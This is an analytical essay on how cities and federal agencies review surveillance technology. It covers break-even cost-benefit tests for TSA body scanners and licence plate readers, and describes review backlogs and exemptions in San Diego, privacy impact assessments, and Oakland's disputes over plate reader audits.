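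Sunstein also considers the objection that some things have no proper price. People value dignity differently from money, and a few rights, such as freedom from torture, may rule out trade-offs. But a government that spends $50 million to protect dignity has decided, at least implicitly, that the protection is worth at least that much. This argument is strong for decisions about public spending. It is weaker for surveillance, because some opponents deny that the police may take the information at all. On their view, a small estimated loss would not justify the surveillance, just as the city could not justify an unlawful search by showing that residents lost only a few dollars each.

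Masur and Posner think the break-even calculation is useless because it gives a threshold but no way to tell whether the true value is above or below it. An official who concludes that the benefit must be above 5 cents is relying on some rough idea of its size. Masur and Posner would require the official to publish that idea as a single best estimate, with a statement of confidence.

Their example is a factory chemical that causes cancer in rats at huge doses. No one has studied its effect on people, and face masks for the workers would cost $1 million. A regulator with long experience guesses that 1% of 100 exposed workers will die and that half of them will get ten headaches each, which a worker would pay $20 to avoid. At $6 million per death, the benefit is:

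(100 × 0.01 × $6,000,000) + (50 × 10 × $20) = $6,010,000

The masks pass easily, but nearly all of the result comes from the guess of 1%. At about one death in 600 workers, the masks would only just break even. Masur and Posner accept that the number is a guess and would require the agency to plan how to test it, revise it as evidence arrives, and reconsider the rule if it no longer passed. They would have the White House check whether an agency's guesses tended to be accurate and whether two agencies were valuing the same harm, such as a headache, differently.

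An agency could choose guesses that favour its own project. Masur and Posner answer that officials rely on guesses anyway, and that a published guess is easier to challenge. This works well when the harm eventually leaves evidence. For example, a police department could predict two improper searches of its licence plate database a year, and auditors could then find nine. A guess about the unease of ordinary drivers is harder to challenge, because no later event will reveal the true value of that harm. Masur and Posner say a regulator with no new information about drone spying should keep its first estimate. For a diffuse harm, that could mean keeping the police department's first guess indefinitely.

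Break-even analysis is safer in that situation because it openly leaves the disputed value unspecified, but it can also become an excuse for not collecting data. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes it unless it diverts attention and money from measuring the benefits. It makes sense to estimate whatever an audit could later check, such as the number of improper searches, and to calculate a break-even threshold for the rest.

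### The airport body scanner rule

Acquisti and colleagues give a stranger's glimpse of one's naked body as an example of a harm that is hard to price. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens US airline passengers, had to deal with almost exactly that harm after it began using body scanners in 2008. Unlike metal detectors, the scanners can find plastic explosives under clothing, but the early versions produced an image of each passenger's body.

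The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and two individuals sued. In July 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected their constitutional and statutory objections to the scanners themselves. But Ginsburg (2011), writing for the court in *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v DHS, et al*, held that the agency had not justified its failure to announce the policy and invite comments first. The TSA kept using the machines while it complied. It proposed a rule in March 2013, and in July 2015 petitioners asked the court to compel a final one, in a petition published by the Rutherford Institute.

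TSA published that final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, in 2016, more than four and a half years after the court's order. The agency estimated the cost of the scanners from 2008 to 2017 at $2.15 billion, including $1.44 billion from before 2015. The Mercatus Center described the analysis accompanying the 2013 proposal as an attempt to justify a decision the agency had already made.

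The TSA added a break-even test after commenters asked for one. It estimated the loss if a bomber destroyed an aircraft, for each of five aircraft types. For a Boeing 737-700, it multiplied the average number of people on board by $9.1 million per life and added the cost of the aircraft and the emergency response, for a total of $1.075 billion. The scanners cost about $205 million a year, so they would pay for themselves by preventing one such attack every 5.25 years. For an Airbus A380, with a loss of $4.8 billion, they would break even by preventing one attack every 23.5 years.

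The TSA did not estimate how many attacks the scanners would prevent, and it kept its information on their effectiveness secret. Some commenters cited research finding that the scanners would have to prevent more than one attack every two years to justify their cost. The TSA pointed out that its test understated the benefits because it left out wider economic damage, but the test also understated the costs, since it did not count privacy.

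Advocacy groups had asked the TSA to include privacy. The agency replied that it could not put a dollar value on "perceived" privacy issues and that no commenter had supplied a method. But the TSA was responsible for justifying the rule, so it is odd for the agency to rely on its critics' failure to measure the harm.

The full analysis discussed privacy in words, but little of this discussion reached the summary tables. The official accounting statement describes the unquantified security benefits in a sentence and enters unquantified costs as "N/A". The table of alternatives lists "no additional perceived privacy concerns" as an advantage of using metal detectors alone, but does not list privacy as a disadvantage of scanners. By contrast, the TSA put a dollar value on delay, estimating that a passenger who refused the scanner and waited for a pat-down lost 150 seconds, worth $1.88.

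That $1.88 could have been a starting point for valuing privacy. About 1% of passengers opted out, giving up $1.88 of time and accepting a hand search. Avoiding the scanner was worth at least that much to them, although some were worried about radiation. The choices of the other 99% are harder to interpret, because many may have disliked the scanner but disliked a hand search more.

The agency could also have run the break-even test on privacy. Its opt-out figures imply very roughly 220 million scans a year from 2015 to 2017, when the scanners cost about $236 million a year. The table below shows how much harm per scan would cancel the benefit, using the TSA's loss figure of $1.434 billion for a Boeing 737-800.

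| Scanners prevent one attack every | Benefit left after costs, per year | Break-even harm per scan |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $3 million | 2 cents |
| 5 years | $51 million | 23 cents |
| 2 years | $481 million | $2.19 |
| 1 year | $1,198 million | $5.45 |

Most people would probably accept the loss of privacy if the scanners prevented an attack every year, but if they prevented one every six years, even slight embarrassment would be enough for the harms to outweigh the benefits. The TSA's test doesn't distinguish between these cases because it treats any result above the threshold as a pass.

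Opponents went back to court and argued that the TSA had given passengers' privacy too little weight. The TSA had not priced the harm to privacy, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017), a short unpublished ruling that deferred to the agency on national security. The EPA had fared worse in 2015, when the Supreme Court ruled against its limits on mercury from power plants. According to Masur and Posner, the EPA had left some mercury-related benefits unpriced and counted only about $5 million of them against $9.6 billion in costs. They write that this imbalance influenced the court, although the legal ground was that the agency had failed to consider cost early enough.

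Passengers got more privacy through legislation. In 2012 Congress required software that shows the operator a generic outline instead of the passenger's own body, and every scanner had it by May 2013. Legislators did not need to put a monetary value on embarrassment to judge the new software better, because it found the same objects without showing the passenger's body.

### A plate reader at 3.7 cents a scan

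Seattle's police have recorded about 37,000 licence plates a day, or some 13.5 million a year. Suppose that the readers bring the city a net benefit of $500,000 a year before anyone counts privacy. This figure is invented, because the city has not published one. The break-even harm is then:

$500,000 / 13,500,000 = $0.037

The programme makes Seattle worse off if the average scan does more than 3.7 cents of harm. Nobody has measured that harm, and the experiments suggest that measuring it might not settle the question. At the ratio Winegar and Sunstein found, drivers who would pay 1 cent to avoid a scan would demand 16 cents to allow one. The programme would then pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

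For a car that passes a reader once a day, the break-even point is about $1.13 a month, less than the $2 a month that people want for sharing their location. The comparison is loose because a phone company's record of someone's location is far more complete than one scan a day, and a phone company has no power to arrest people.

An average also hides how the harm arises. One scan shows that a car was on a certain street, but a year of scans can show where the driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, so the harm probably grows faster than the number of scans. Some of the harm also falls on very few people. If ten people a year each suffered $50,000 of harm from misuse, such as an officer tracking a former partner, that would also cancel out the $500,000. "Ten serious abuses" sounds much worse than "3.7 cents a scan", and a department could choose whichever sounded better, so a council should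 ask for both.

The benefit side of the calculation is no firmer. The Seattle police cited six arrests in support of its readers but gave no dates. Even if all six happened in one year and the system cost nothing to run, each arrest would have to be worth more than $83,000 to produce the assumed benefit. If the arrests were spread over several years, the figure would be higher. An arrest also doesn't count as a benefit of the readers if officers would have found the suspect without them.

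Oakland's privacy commission looked for cases in which plate readers had been decisive, and found one in which they were instrumental. It also found that most searches took place within 48 hours of the scan, although the police kept the data for two years. The timing of searches is more useful to a council than a total for the whole programme, because it lets the council decide on retention separately. Suppose that $25,000 of Seattle's assumed $500,000 benefit came from scans more than a week old. Keeping scans that long would then be worthwhile only if it added less than about 0.2 cents of harm per scan. A council unsure whether the programme's harm is below 3.7 cents per scan might easily conclude that long retention adds more than 0.2 cents.

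The police could improve these estimates at little cost by logging, for each search, the age of the scan, the type of crime and whether the result changed the investigation. The value of a driver's privacy would remain disputed, but the council would at least know how much the city benefited in return.

Agencies can also stop valuing effects they used to value, as the EPA did when it left health out of the dollar figures for its January 2026 gas turbine rule. Cleaner air is a diffuse benefit, worth a little to each of millions of people, and economists had already estimated its dollar value, which nobody has yet done for the harm of a plate scan. Even if the EPA no longer trusted those estimates, it could have calculated how large the health benefits would have to be to justify a stricter limit, and let readers compare that threshold with its earlier figures.

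## Reviewers' time, staff and workload

Testing a police department's figures takes hours, and many of the people who review surveillance proposals are volunteers with other jobs. San Diego, for example, gave its volunteers far more than they could read and then tried several remedies in turn.

### One year for 300 tools

San Diego's ordinance took effect in September 2022 and gave departments a year to win approval for every surveillance tool they already used. The city would have to stop using any tool that had not completed the full procedure, from impact report to council vote, by then. While the law was still a proposal, the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst had warned about the staff time and consultants' fees involved, and about disruption if existing tools were not approved.

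San Diego's review board first met in March 2023, halfway through the year allowed for reviews, according to Governing's *Just 3 Months Left for San Diego to Review Surveillance Tech*. It spent much of its first three meetings on the police proposal for 500 streetlight cameras. By June, no tool had cleared the process, though the police had published reports on more than 70, including a genetic analyser and GPS trackers for bicycles. Holding a separate meeting on each of 70 tools in each of the nine council districts would have required 630 meetings.

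Across all departments, the list passed 300 tools. StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego* reports that Chloe Madison, an adviser to Mayor Todd Gloria, multiplied 300 tools by nine districts and told the council that the law meant about 2,700 meetings a year. That estimate was too high, because an existing tool needed only one round of meetings, not one a year, and a department could present many tools at once. The police had planned to present all 70 or so of theirs at a church and relay the presentation to a site in each of the other eight districts. Seth Hall of the TRUST SD Coalition, which helped write the law, compared the idea to "The Hunger Games". It has since become normal practice. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* describes one central meeting, broadcast to other sites where an officer takes questions.

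In July 2023 San Diego's city council voted unanimously to move the deadline for approving the city's surveillance technology to September 2026. The mayor had first asked the council to abolish the deadline, and privacy campaigners had proposed a three-year extension instead, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology*. Getting through 300 tools in 38 months would mean handling about eight a month. The board's chair, Ike Anyanetu, told the council that the city could meet the new deadline at roughly that pace.

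It is hard to see how monthly meetings could accommodate reviews of 300 tools. Anyanetu and Parsi wrote in a November 2023 memo, *Amendments to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance*, that an average proposal takes two to three meetings at most, including subcommittees and special sessions. At two meetings each, 300 tools would need 600 agenda slots, or 16 at every monthly meeting. Each would get less than eight minutes of a two-hour meeting.

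The threat of a shutdown was supposed to make departments hurry, and the ACLU's model bill relies on the same threat. It failed in San Diego because it was too severe to carry out. The law covered the emergency dispatch system, officers' body cameras and the GPS units on rubbish trucks. A council can credibly threaten to switch off one camera network, but nobody believed San Diego's council would switch off emergency dispatch, so late departments had little to fear. Anyanetu and Parsi noted that every other Californian law of this kind let departments keep using existing tools until the council rejected them. That rule is more credible, but it gives departments a reason never to bring their tools to the council.

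### Tools the city exempted

Gloria's office argued that the real problem was the definition of surveillance technology. The city's list included Google Maps and software for sending email newsletters, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). Reviewing newsletter software is a poor use of reviewers' time because it leaves them less time for plate readers.

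Anyanetu and Parsi accepted that there was too much to review but disputed the list of tools. They had found dozens on it that the law already exempted, and many duplicates that one policy could cover. They pointed out that San Francisco had recently written a single social media policy for 24 departments. They also accused unnamed opponents of the law of listing "everything under the sun" to make the work look impossible. If they were right, the city could have dropped much of the list without changing the law.

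The council changed the law anyway, by 6 votes to 2 in January 2024 and again on a second vote in February. Many of the exemptions in San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) are for routine technology such as photocopiers, payroll systems and search engines, as the mayor's examples suggested. But the city also no longer reviews fixed security cameras that protect its property, databases run by other public agencies, or technology that its staff use on federal task forces. One of the exempt databases, a regional police network called ARJIS, is open to US Customs and Border Protection.

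Councilmember Raul Campillo added another exemption during the January meeting, for software that the police use to analyse data from tools already approved or exempt. Council President Sean Elo-Rivera objected that such software "supercharges" an approved tool. His objection is a good one, because the harm a camera does changes when a computer can search its footage and an officer no longer has to watch it.

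In spring 2026, Axios reported that the police had a contract for Flock Nova, a software product from the company that supplied their plate readers. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) says the board had not been told about the contract. When members raised it at their April meeting, the city attorney told them that it was only a trial and not a surveillance technology for them to review. Tim Blood, who now chairs the board, asked for a formal role in deciding what counts as surveillance technology.

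As Blood's request suggests, exempting a tool means there is no report for anyone to criticise later, whereas even a rushed review produces one. Exemptions by category also become outdated. Anyanetu and Parsi warned the council against copying Berkeley's exemption for fixed cameras on city property, because cameras that Berkeley had treated as exempt turned out to contain face recognition software.

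### A board without a quorum

Pegah Parsi, then the board's vice chair, told Courthouse News that keeping up with the reviews had required up to 100 hours of unpaid work in some months, more than half the hours of a full-time job. Parsi still opposed the exemptions, fearing that the police would start using tools the public did not know about.

Some of the pressure on reviewers came from departments submitting documents in large batches. In November 2023 the police sent the board 24 impact reports and use policies together, and the board had its usual 90 days to advise on all of them. Anyanetu and Parsi asked how the police had produced 24 sets of documents so quickly if the paperwork was as heavy as the city claimed. They added that some must have been ready earlier, and that sending those first would have given everybody more time. The mayor's office had already proposed cutting the review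 period to 60 days. Board members testified that this would be unworkable, and the council kept it at 90.

KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) reports that three board members left between February and April 2024. A fourth, Khalid Alexander, resigned in June, which left too few for a quorum, and the board cancelled its June and July meetings.

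In May, the police had presented the board with a proposal to place streetlight cameras anywhere within zones of about 16 blocks instead of naming each pole. The board was unable to meet, and the police didn't wait for the 90 days to run out. The city attorney's office agreed that they could go ahead, and a council committee approved the plan in July. Captain Jeff Jordon said that waiting would mean turning "a blind eye" to crime.

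Alexander thought Mayor Gloria was leaving seats empty on purpose. The mayor's office replied that the seats were hard to fill because they all demand a lot of work and several require a particular profession, such as one reserved for an accountant or auditor. Both explanations could be true. The office had received 12 applications in a year and interviewed three people in six months, which looks more like a lack of interest from the office than a lack of applicants. But the city charter requires the council to fill any seat that has been empty for 45 days, and the council had not done so either.

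The vacancies did not hurt the departments, whatever the motive behind them, because under the 90-day rule a board that cannot meet has the same effect as a board that does not object. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) recorded another resignation in March 2026, and in July two of its nine seats were vacant.

### The second deadline

By April 2026 the police had approval for 54 tools, and the mayor's staff told the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board to expect about 24 more from other departments. Staff hoped to complete those reviews by September. In July, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026), all 24 were still waiting, and the departments responsible, about 11 of them, were still writing their documents. Staff now hoped to start the reviews by September. The chair then told members that the August meeting was cancelled and that the next would be on 10 September (Blood,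 2026, *Privacy Advisory Board*).

The deadline was 9 September, four years after the law took effect. There was no regular meeting in the two months before it, so the 24 tools were almost certainly still unreviewed by then.

The 2024 amendments changed the deadline into the date from which departments must start taking their existing tools through the normal procedure, sending the board at least one a month. At that minimum rate, 24 tools would take two years, until about September 2028. The four-meeting limit on unapproved tools starts only once the council has considered a tool, which is a long way off for a department still drafting its report.

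The 54 police tools and the 24 still waiting total 78, compared with more than 300 on the city's original list. Other departments had also won some approvals, such as the fire department's for its drones, and the city will have retired some old equipment. But it seems to have cleared most of the backlog by exempting, merging or reclassifying tools. The board had asked for some of these changes, but not for the exemption of police databases.

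### Shorter lists elsewhere

Seattle had far fewer tools than San Diego, with 26 technologies on its 2019 list, but it also fell years behind. Its difficulty was the length of the impact reports, two of which ran to 327 and 353 pages. A volunteer who read a page every two minutes would need almost 23 hours for those two, before calling another city or checking any claims. Seattle's volunteers did find errors in the reports, so some of them evidently read closely. But reducing the number of tools doesn't help reviewers much if each remaining report grows to hundreds of pages.

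Seattle's reviewers could also expect little help from residents. On average, nine members of the public commented on each technology. In San Diego, one resident told the council that a meeting on police body cameras drew five residents and two officers, and called it a waste of tax dollars. But the video of one board meeting about the streetlight cameras received nearly 400 comments, more than 80% of them against the plan.

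Political scientists who compare objectors to fire alarms would expect public scrutiny to be uneven, because people respond to the tools they have heard of. The minutes of the board's April 2026 meeting on the police department's 54 tools record nearly 40 comments, and the only supplier anyone named was Flock, which sells plate readers. An advisory board can therefore count on the public to point out problems with plate readers, but it will have to find the problems in the other tools itself.

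Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine volunteer members, no full-time staff and a more manageable workload. It obtained the conditions on drones and live-stream cameras described earlier, as well as the withdrawal of the Chinatown camera grant. The Chinatown debate took several meetings, which a board with 16 items on its agenda would not have had time for.

### Hours per case

Professional reviewers at OIRA and the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board have had similar caseloads, at about 11 to 13 cases per person each year. OIRA completed 6,194 reviews between October 2001 and June 2011, or about 635 a year, with a staff of roughly 50. The Board, which now has nine full-time members, had seven in 2018, when it examined 76 impact assessments. San Diego's plan to review 300 tools in 38 months would have given each of its nine volunteers about 10 or 11 a year.

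The difference is in the hours reviewers work. The table assumes that a full-time reviewer works 1,700 hours a year. It shows San Diego's board twice, once assuming that members work 10 hours a month and once assuming that they all work as many hours as Parsi did in the busiest months.

| Reviewer | People | Cases a year | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 10 hours a month each | 9 | 95 | 11 |
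| San Diego, 100 hours a month each | 9 | 95 | 114 |
| OIRA, 2001–11 | 50 | 635 | 134 |
| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2018 | 7 | 76 | 157 |

These figures are rough. OIRA's staff also approve government forms, so each rule gets fewer hours than the table's figures imply, and the European board has a secretariat not counted in the table. A pollution rule is also more complicated than a bicycle tracker. But the gap is roughly tenfold, and San Diego could have closed it only if all nine volunteers had worked all year as Parsi did in the worst months.

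Professional reviewers are also under pressure. Since 2025, OIRA has had more agencies to review and much shorter time limits for deregulatory rules. A short limit can overload a paid office, just as a delivery of 24 policies overloaded San Diego's volunteers.

### What each remedy gives up

Extending a deadline is the easiest remedy, but it delays protection for the people the law was meant to help. In 2023 Hall called the original one-year grace period "borrowing against the protections of San Diegans", and the council then added three more years. An extension is reasonable if the city uses the time. San Diego's departments were still drafting documents two months before the extended deadline, which suggests that many of them had put off the work until the new deadline was near.

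Batching lets a board or council deal with many tools in one vote, as San Diego's council did with 54 police tools in December 2025. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board handled the same 54 better in April 2026 by separating out the licence plate readers, so members could oppose one tool without holding up the rest. According to its *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026), the board accepted the other 53 together, on the expectation that the police would carry out its written recommendations, and rejected further use of the plate readers until the police had done so.

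They also passed 53 tools in one vote. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board has received police policies for a GPS tracker for bicycles and for GrayKey, which extracts data from locked phones. A batch can easily contain both, and a member with doubts about one has to ask for a separate vote. Shared policies, the remedy Anyanetu and Parsi preferred for duplicates, can also group tools that are too different. One policy for 24 departments' social media accounts is sensible, but New York's police stretched a camera policy to cover their walking robot.

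San Diego's ordinance requires triage, which means spending the most time on the most dangerous tools. The board must rank existing tools by their potential effect on civil rights and liberties, while listening to staff about which ones the city most needs. But in July 2026 the board scheduled the last 24 tools by department, because members thought that would be most efficient. The city attorney's office comes first, then homelessness services, then the library. This spares a department's staff from coming back repeatedly, and it may do little harm if the 24 tools are mostly minor. However, the most dangerous of them could be in the parks department, near the end of a two-year queue.

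The board must rank tools by danger before it has reviewed any of them, so it has to rely on departments' short descriptions. A tool that sounds harmless will wait longest, even if it is dangerous. A quick first check by someone with technical knowledge, such as a paid staff member, would help.

San Francisco employs a manager for surveillance and privacy technology, who briefed San Diego's board in September 2025, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2025). In San Diego, the board's staff liaison is an adviser to the mayor. This helps the board get documents from departments, but it leaves the board dependent on the office of the mayor, who runs most of those departments and campaigned to narrow the law. An analyst who answered to the council or the board would be more useful. At an assumed $150,000 a year, the analyst would cost about 1% of the city's contract for the plate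 readers and streetlight cameras. A city also has to be willing to keep funding the position after the analyst finds problems.

More hours of review probably would not have changed the largest decision, which was on streetlight cameras and plate readers. The board spent most of its first months on them, questioned the police, heard hundreds of objections and advised the council to reject them. The council approved them in August 2023. The members who voted for the cameras had enough analysis, but they disagreed with it or wanted the cameras despite it.

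Extra staff might have made more difference to how the system worked after it was approved. An analyst might have tested outside agencies' access before launch, or asked whether the use policy let internal affairs search for an officer's car. Neither step would have changed the council's vote count in 2023 or shown up in counts of tools, pages and hours. It would be more informative to follow two groups of similar tools through the same council, one with an analyst's report and one without, and compare the conditions the council attached and the misuse auditors later found. The 24 tools still in San Diego's queue would be a reasonable sample.

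## Case studies, audits and court cases

Individual cases can show who checked a justification document, what they asked for and what happened when they found a fault. One of the most useful comparisons is between two federal departments, because both had to assess the same kind of technology under the same law.

### One law, two federal departments

In the mid-2000s the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security both planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Machines can read these chips without contact, so a stranger with the right equipment might be able to read them secretly, a practice called skimming. Both departments had to write a privacy impact assessment. The Office of Management and Budget had told agencies to use these assessments to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain their final choice.

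*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) reports that the State Department's assessment of its electronic passport ran to seven paragraphs and did not mention the chip or name any risks. When the department proposed the passport in February 2005, it rejected encryption because the chip held only what was already printed on the data page. But a traveller chooses when to open a passport and would not know that someone nearby was reading the chip. Internal documents obtained through a freedom of information request show that officials had discussed skimming in January 2003. They ordered no tests until February 2005, months after they had finished the assessment.

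After public criticism, the department shielded the cover and added encryption and a code that limited access to authorised readers. The passport launched a year late. The public could comment because the passport needed a formal rule, but agencies often buy information systems without one. For those systems, a weak assessment may get no outside scrutiny until the agency has spent the money.

Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left across a land border. The chips would hold only a number linking to a database. The department wrote two assessments of the programme, eight and 33 pages long, with charts listing each threat and the measure against it. Its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met privacy and immigration groups, and later assessments reflected points they had raised. The department did not have to write these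 assessments, because the budget office let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held data about foreigners.

Bamberger and Mulligan credit Kelly's position, her staff and an outside committee for the difference. Congress had written her post into law, the first of its kind in the federal government. She reported directly to the department's secretary, Tom Ridge, and kept the department and the White House from editing her assessments. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a job that was vacant for more than a year from 2005. Kelly hired technologists as well as lawyers and placed privacy officers in the operating units, including the border programme. She also persuaded Ridge to set up a committee of experts, mostly from business and universities, which questioned officials every quarter.

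The committee is the least convincing of these explanations because Homeland Security announced its first members in February 2005, and both assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan describe date from 2004. The committee could have influenced only the later debate.

Homeland Security abandoned the chips in 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments contributed greatly to that decision. However, tests had found the chips unreliable, and a chip could not show that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Those problems were reason enough to drop the programme, regardless of privacy.

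Careful work on one programme did not spread across the department. In the 2006 fiscal year, 76% of Homeland Security's covered systems lacked a complete and current assessment, compared with 16% across the government. When Kelly left, her post stayed empty for ten months, and her successor had less privacy experience and asserted the office's authority less. Bamberger and Mulligan reasonably take this decline as support for their account, since the staff had changed under the same law. It also means a legal duty to assess achieved little without someone in the department who wanted to carry it out.

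Courts could have put pressure on agencies. Federal agencies resisted environmental impact statements in the early 1970s until judges began to halt projects over them. By 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy impact assessment in court. The campaign group EPIC later tried, and its *Privacy Impact Assessments* describes a case filed in 2011 in which it obtained an assessment from Homeland Security. But in 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington held that EPIC had no standing to sue over the assessments for a planned citizenship question on the census. Few others are likely to succeed if a group that works full time on privacy cannot bring such a case.

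Compliance has remained uneven. EPIC (2024) told the budget office that over the past decade it had found many assessments missing at agencies including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Postal Service. GAO reported in 2022 that agencies did not always begin assessments early enough to affect decisions, and that privacy staff could not hold colleagues accountable for writing them. While Kelly was at Homeland Security, her access to the secretary largely solved the accountability problem there.

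### Advice that a council may ignore

Some cities have an advisory board outside the department that wants the technology. *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (Southerland, 2023) examines four cities that had combined a surveillance ordinance with such a board: Seattle, Berkeley, Oakland and San Francisco. It draws on interviews with people who carried out the reviews, and on minutes, official reports and press coverage.

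Southerland judges the boards by three tests that legal scholars Rahman and Simonson proposed for community control of public bodies: whether the board has power over the decision or can only comment, whether its members come from the communities that surveillance affects most, and whether it acts while the city still has several options.

None of the four boards had power over the decision, and a council could ignore any recommendation without giving a reason. Their membership varied more. Seattle reserved at least five of seven seats for organisations that serve heavily surveilled groups, although three seats were empty at the time of the study. In San Francisco, seven of the panel's eight members were city officials. Timing was poor everywhere because the cities began with tools the police already used, and it is harder to take a tool away than to refuse a new one.

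Seattle's review of licence plate readers shows how much influence an advisory group can have. In April 2019 the city's advisory working group asked the police to search the data only for criminal investigations and to keep scans for 45 days instead of 90. The final policy limited searches to specific criminal investigations but kept the 90-day period. The city's chief technology officer replied that existing policies, training and technical limits already dealt with the group's concerns, and the council approved the readers in early 2021.

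At 37,000 scans a day, the police would hold about 3.3 million scans at any time under a 90-day limit and 1.7 million under a 45-day limit. The council may have had a good reason to prefer the longer limit. If it had been required to give that reason, somebody would have had to find out how often detectives needed a scan more than 45 days old. Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington, a member of the working group, told Southerland that the council often rejected the group's advice. Lee could not say how much weight the advice carried, because the council did not have to explain its decisions.

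Reviewers can also overlook what kind of technology they are reviewing. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, by Young, Katell and Krafft, examined surveillance ordinances in Seattle and five other cities for lessons about regulating algorithms. In some cases, city employees did not recognise that a tool covered by the law relied on an algorithm or machine learning. A plate reader, for example, identifies letters and digits in a photograph, and sometimes gets them wrong. If a department thinks of it as a camera, its report may explain who can see the pictures but omit how often misread plates lead officers to pursue the wrong car. Young and colleagues recommend that laws distinguish more finely between types of information system, so that the report's questions suit the technology.

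Berkeley's reviews were the thinnest of the four. Its Police Review Commission had approved all four technologies it considered, and in its annual report the commission said only that it had reviewed the policies "with the balancing test in mind". The city described one of the technologies, a GPS tracker, as effective against bicycle thieves but gave no figures. In each case the police discussed civil liberties mainly as a matter of data security. Southerland sees this as an example of how a review can become a rubber stamp.

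In 2021 a Police Accountability Board replaced Berkeley's commission, with the power to subpoena records and compel police staff to attend. In March 2026 the board examined the proposed contract with Flock, the plate reader company, clause by clause. Its recommendations (City of Berkeley, 2026) warn of two risks that would not be obvious from a description of the cameras. Flock could transfer the agreement to a company that bought Flock, without asking the city, and it could permanently keep anonymised material derived from the city's data.

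The improvement may be due to the new powers, new members or the national controversy over Flock. The board still does not automatically receive an audit of every tool. The City of Berkeley's *Annual Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) covers seven approved technologies but attaches audits only where police policy requires them, so the police department decides which of its own tools need one.

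### The missing audits in Oakland

Oakland's police promised in their 2016 plate reader policy to audit the system. In September 2021 Brian Hofer, who chaired the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, and the campaign group Secure Justice sued the police department and the city attorney. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) alleges that the department did no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018, and admitted this when the commission asked in February 2021.

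According to the petition, the department made two further admissions to the commission that August. Since 2019, it had kept scans for two years, although its policy set a limit of six months. It had also let the FBI search the data without the requests that the policy required. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, but the commission's records would show whether the department made the admissions.

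The commission also had trouble getting evidence of the system's benefits. In 2019 the police said 147 emails showed successful searches of older scans, which would have helped justify keeping those scans. They did not give the commission the emails and told Hofer to file a public records request. They released some of the emails more than two years later, after repeated threats of a lawsuit. Secure Justice says only one of those released showed plate reader data helping to investigate a crime.

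Meanwhile, the commission had advised the council to ban plate readers for two years. In May 2021 a council committee sent the matter back and told the police to supply the missing information, but the council did not suspend the cameras while it waited.

In October 2022 the council reached a compromise, voting unanimously to cut retention from two years to six months and require quarterly reports, with $16,000 for software to produce them, according to the SF Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries*. Joe DeVries, Oakland's chief privacy officer, had told KALW that the system was harder to weigh than other surveillance tools because, by his estimate, 99% of the drivers it recorded had done nothing wrong (*Oakland City Council vote allows for continued use of automated license plate*, 2022).

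Minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Commission Agenda Packet* (2022) record that members had not yet discussed the merits of the plate reader policy, because the dispute over overdue reports and audits had taken up their time. They had first taken up the technology in March 2019. A department that withholds information can therefore delay a decision on the merits for years and keep the tool in the meantime.

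The city settled Hofer's lawsuit in 2024 and promised to follow a revised policy. In November 2025 Hofer and Secure Justice sued again. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports their claim that the police broke the new rules "from the first day". They allege that the department violated California law by sharing data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and that its own logs recorded millions of searches by outside agencies. The city had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

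A month later Oakland expanded the network, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network amid sharp privacy* (2025). Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* reports that the council voted 7–1 for a contract of about $2 million. The contract keeps about 290 plate readers running and allows up to 40 cameras that officers can turn and zoom. The council banned sharing with immigration authorities, required two approvals for any new data sharing and ordered quarterly independent audits. The vote followed several weeks of conflict, including resignations from the privacy commission.

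Oakland has responded to the same problem with audits in 2016, quarterly reports in 2022, a settlement in 2024 and independent audits in 2025. Using independent auditors is better than asking the police to audit themselves, but still nothing is switched off when a deadline is missed. In June 2026, another revised plate reader policy was on the commission's agenda (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda*, 2026).

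The commission's routine decisions give a misleading impression of this history because they suggest that reviewers approve everything. Minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda Packet* (2025) show members approving a group of annual reports in a single unanimous motion. During the discussion, Hofer added that the benefits outweighed the costs in the drone report. Hofer went to court against the police a few months later.

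### Tools and uses that skipped the review

Some violations never come before a board. In June 2020 a Seattle resident filed a public records request about Clearview AI, a company that identifies people by comparing a photograph with images gathered from the internet. Records suggested that police detectives had been able to use the software since at least September 2019, though no one had submitted it for review. Investigators concluded that one officer had obtained and used it without the department's involvement, and the department reprimanded the officer.

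An approval rule for purchases is poorly suited to this kind of case, because an officer can sign up for a web service without a budget, a contract or a vote. The ordinance still made a difference because, as Southerland notes, it gave investigators a clear rule for judging what the officer had done, though they could apply it only after the resident had found the violation.

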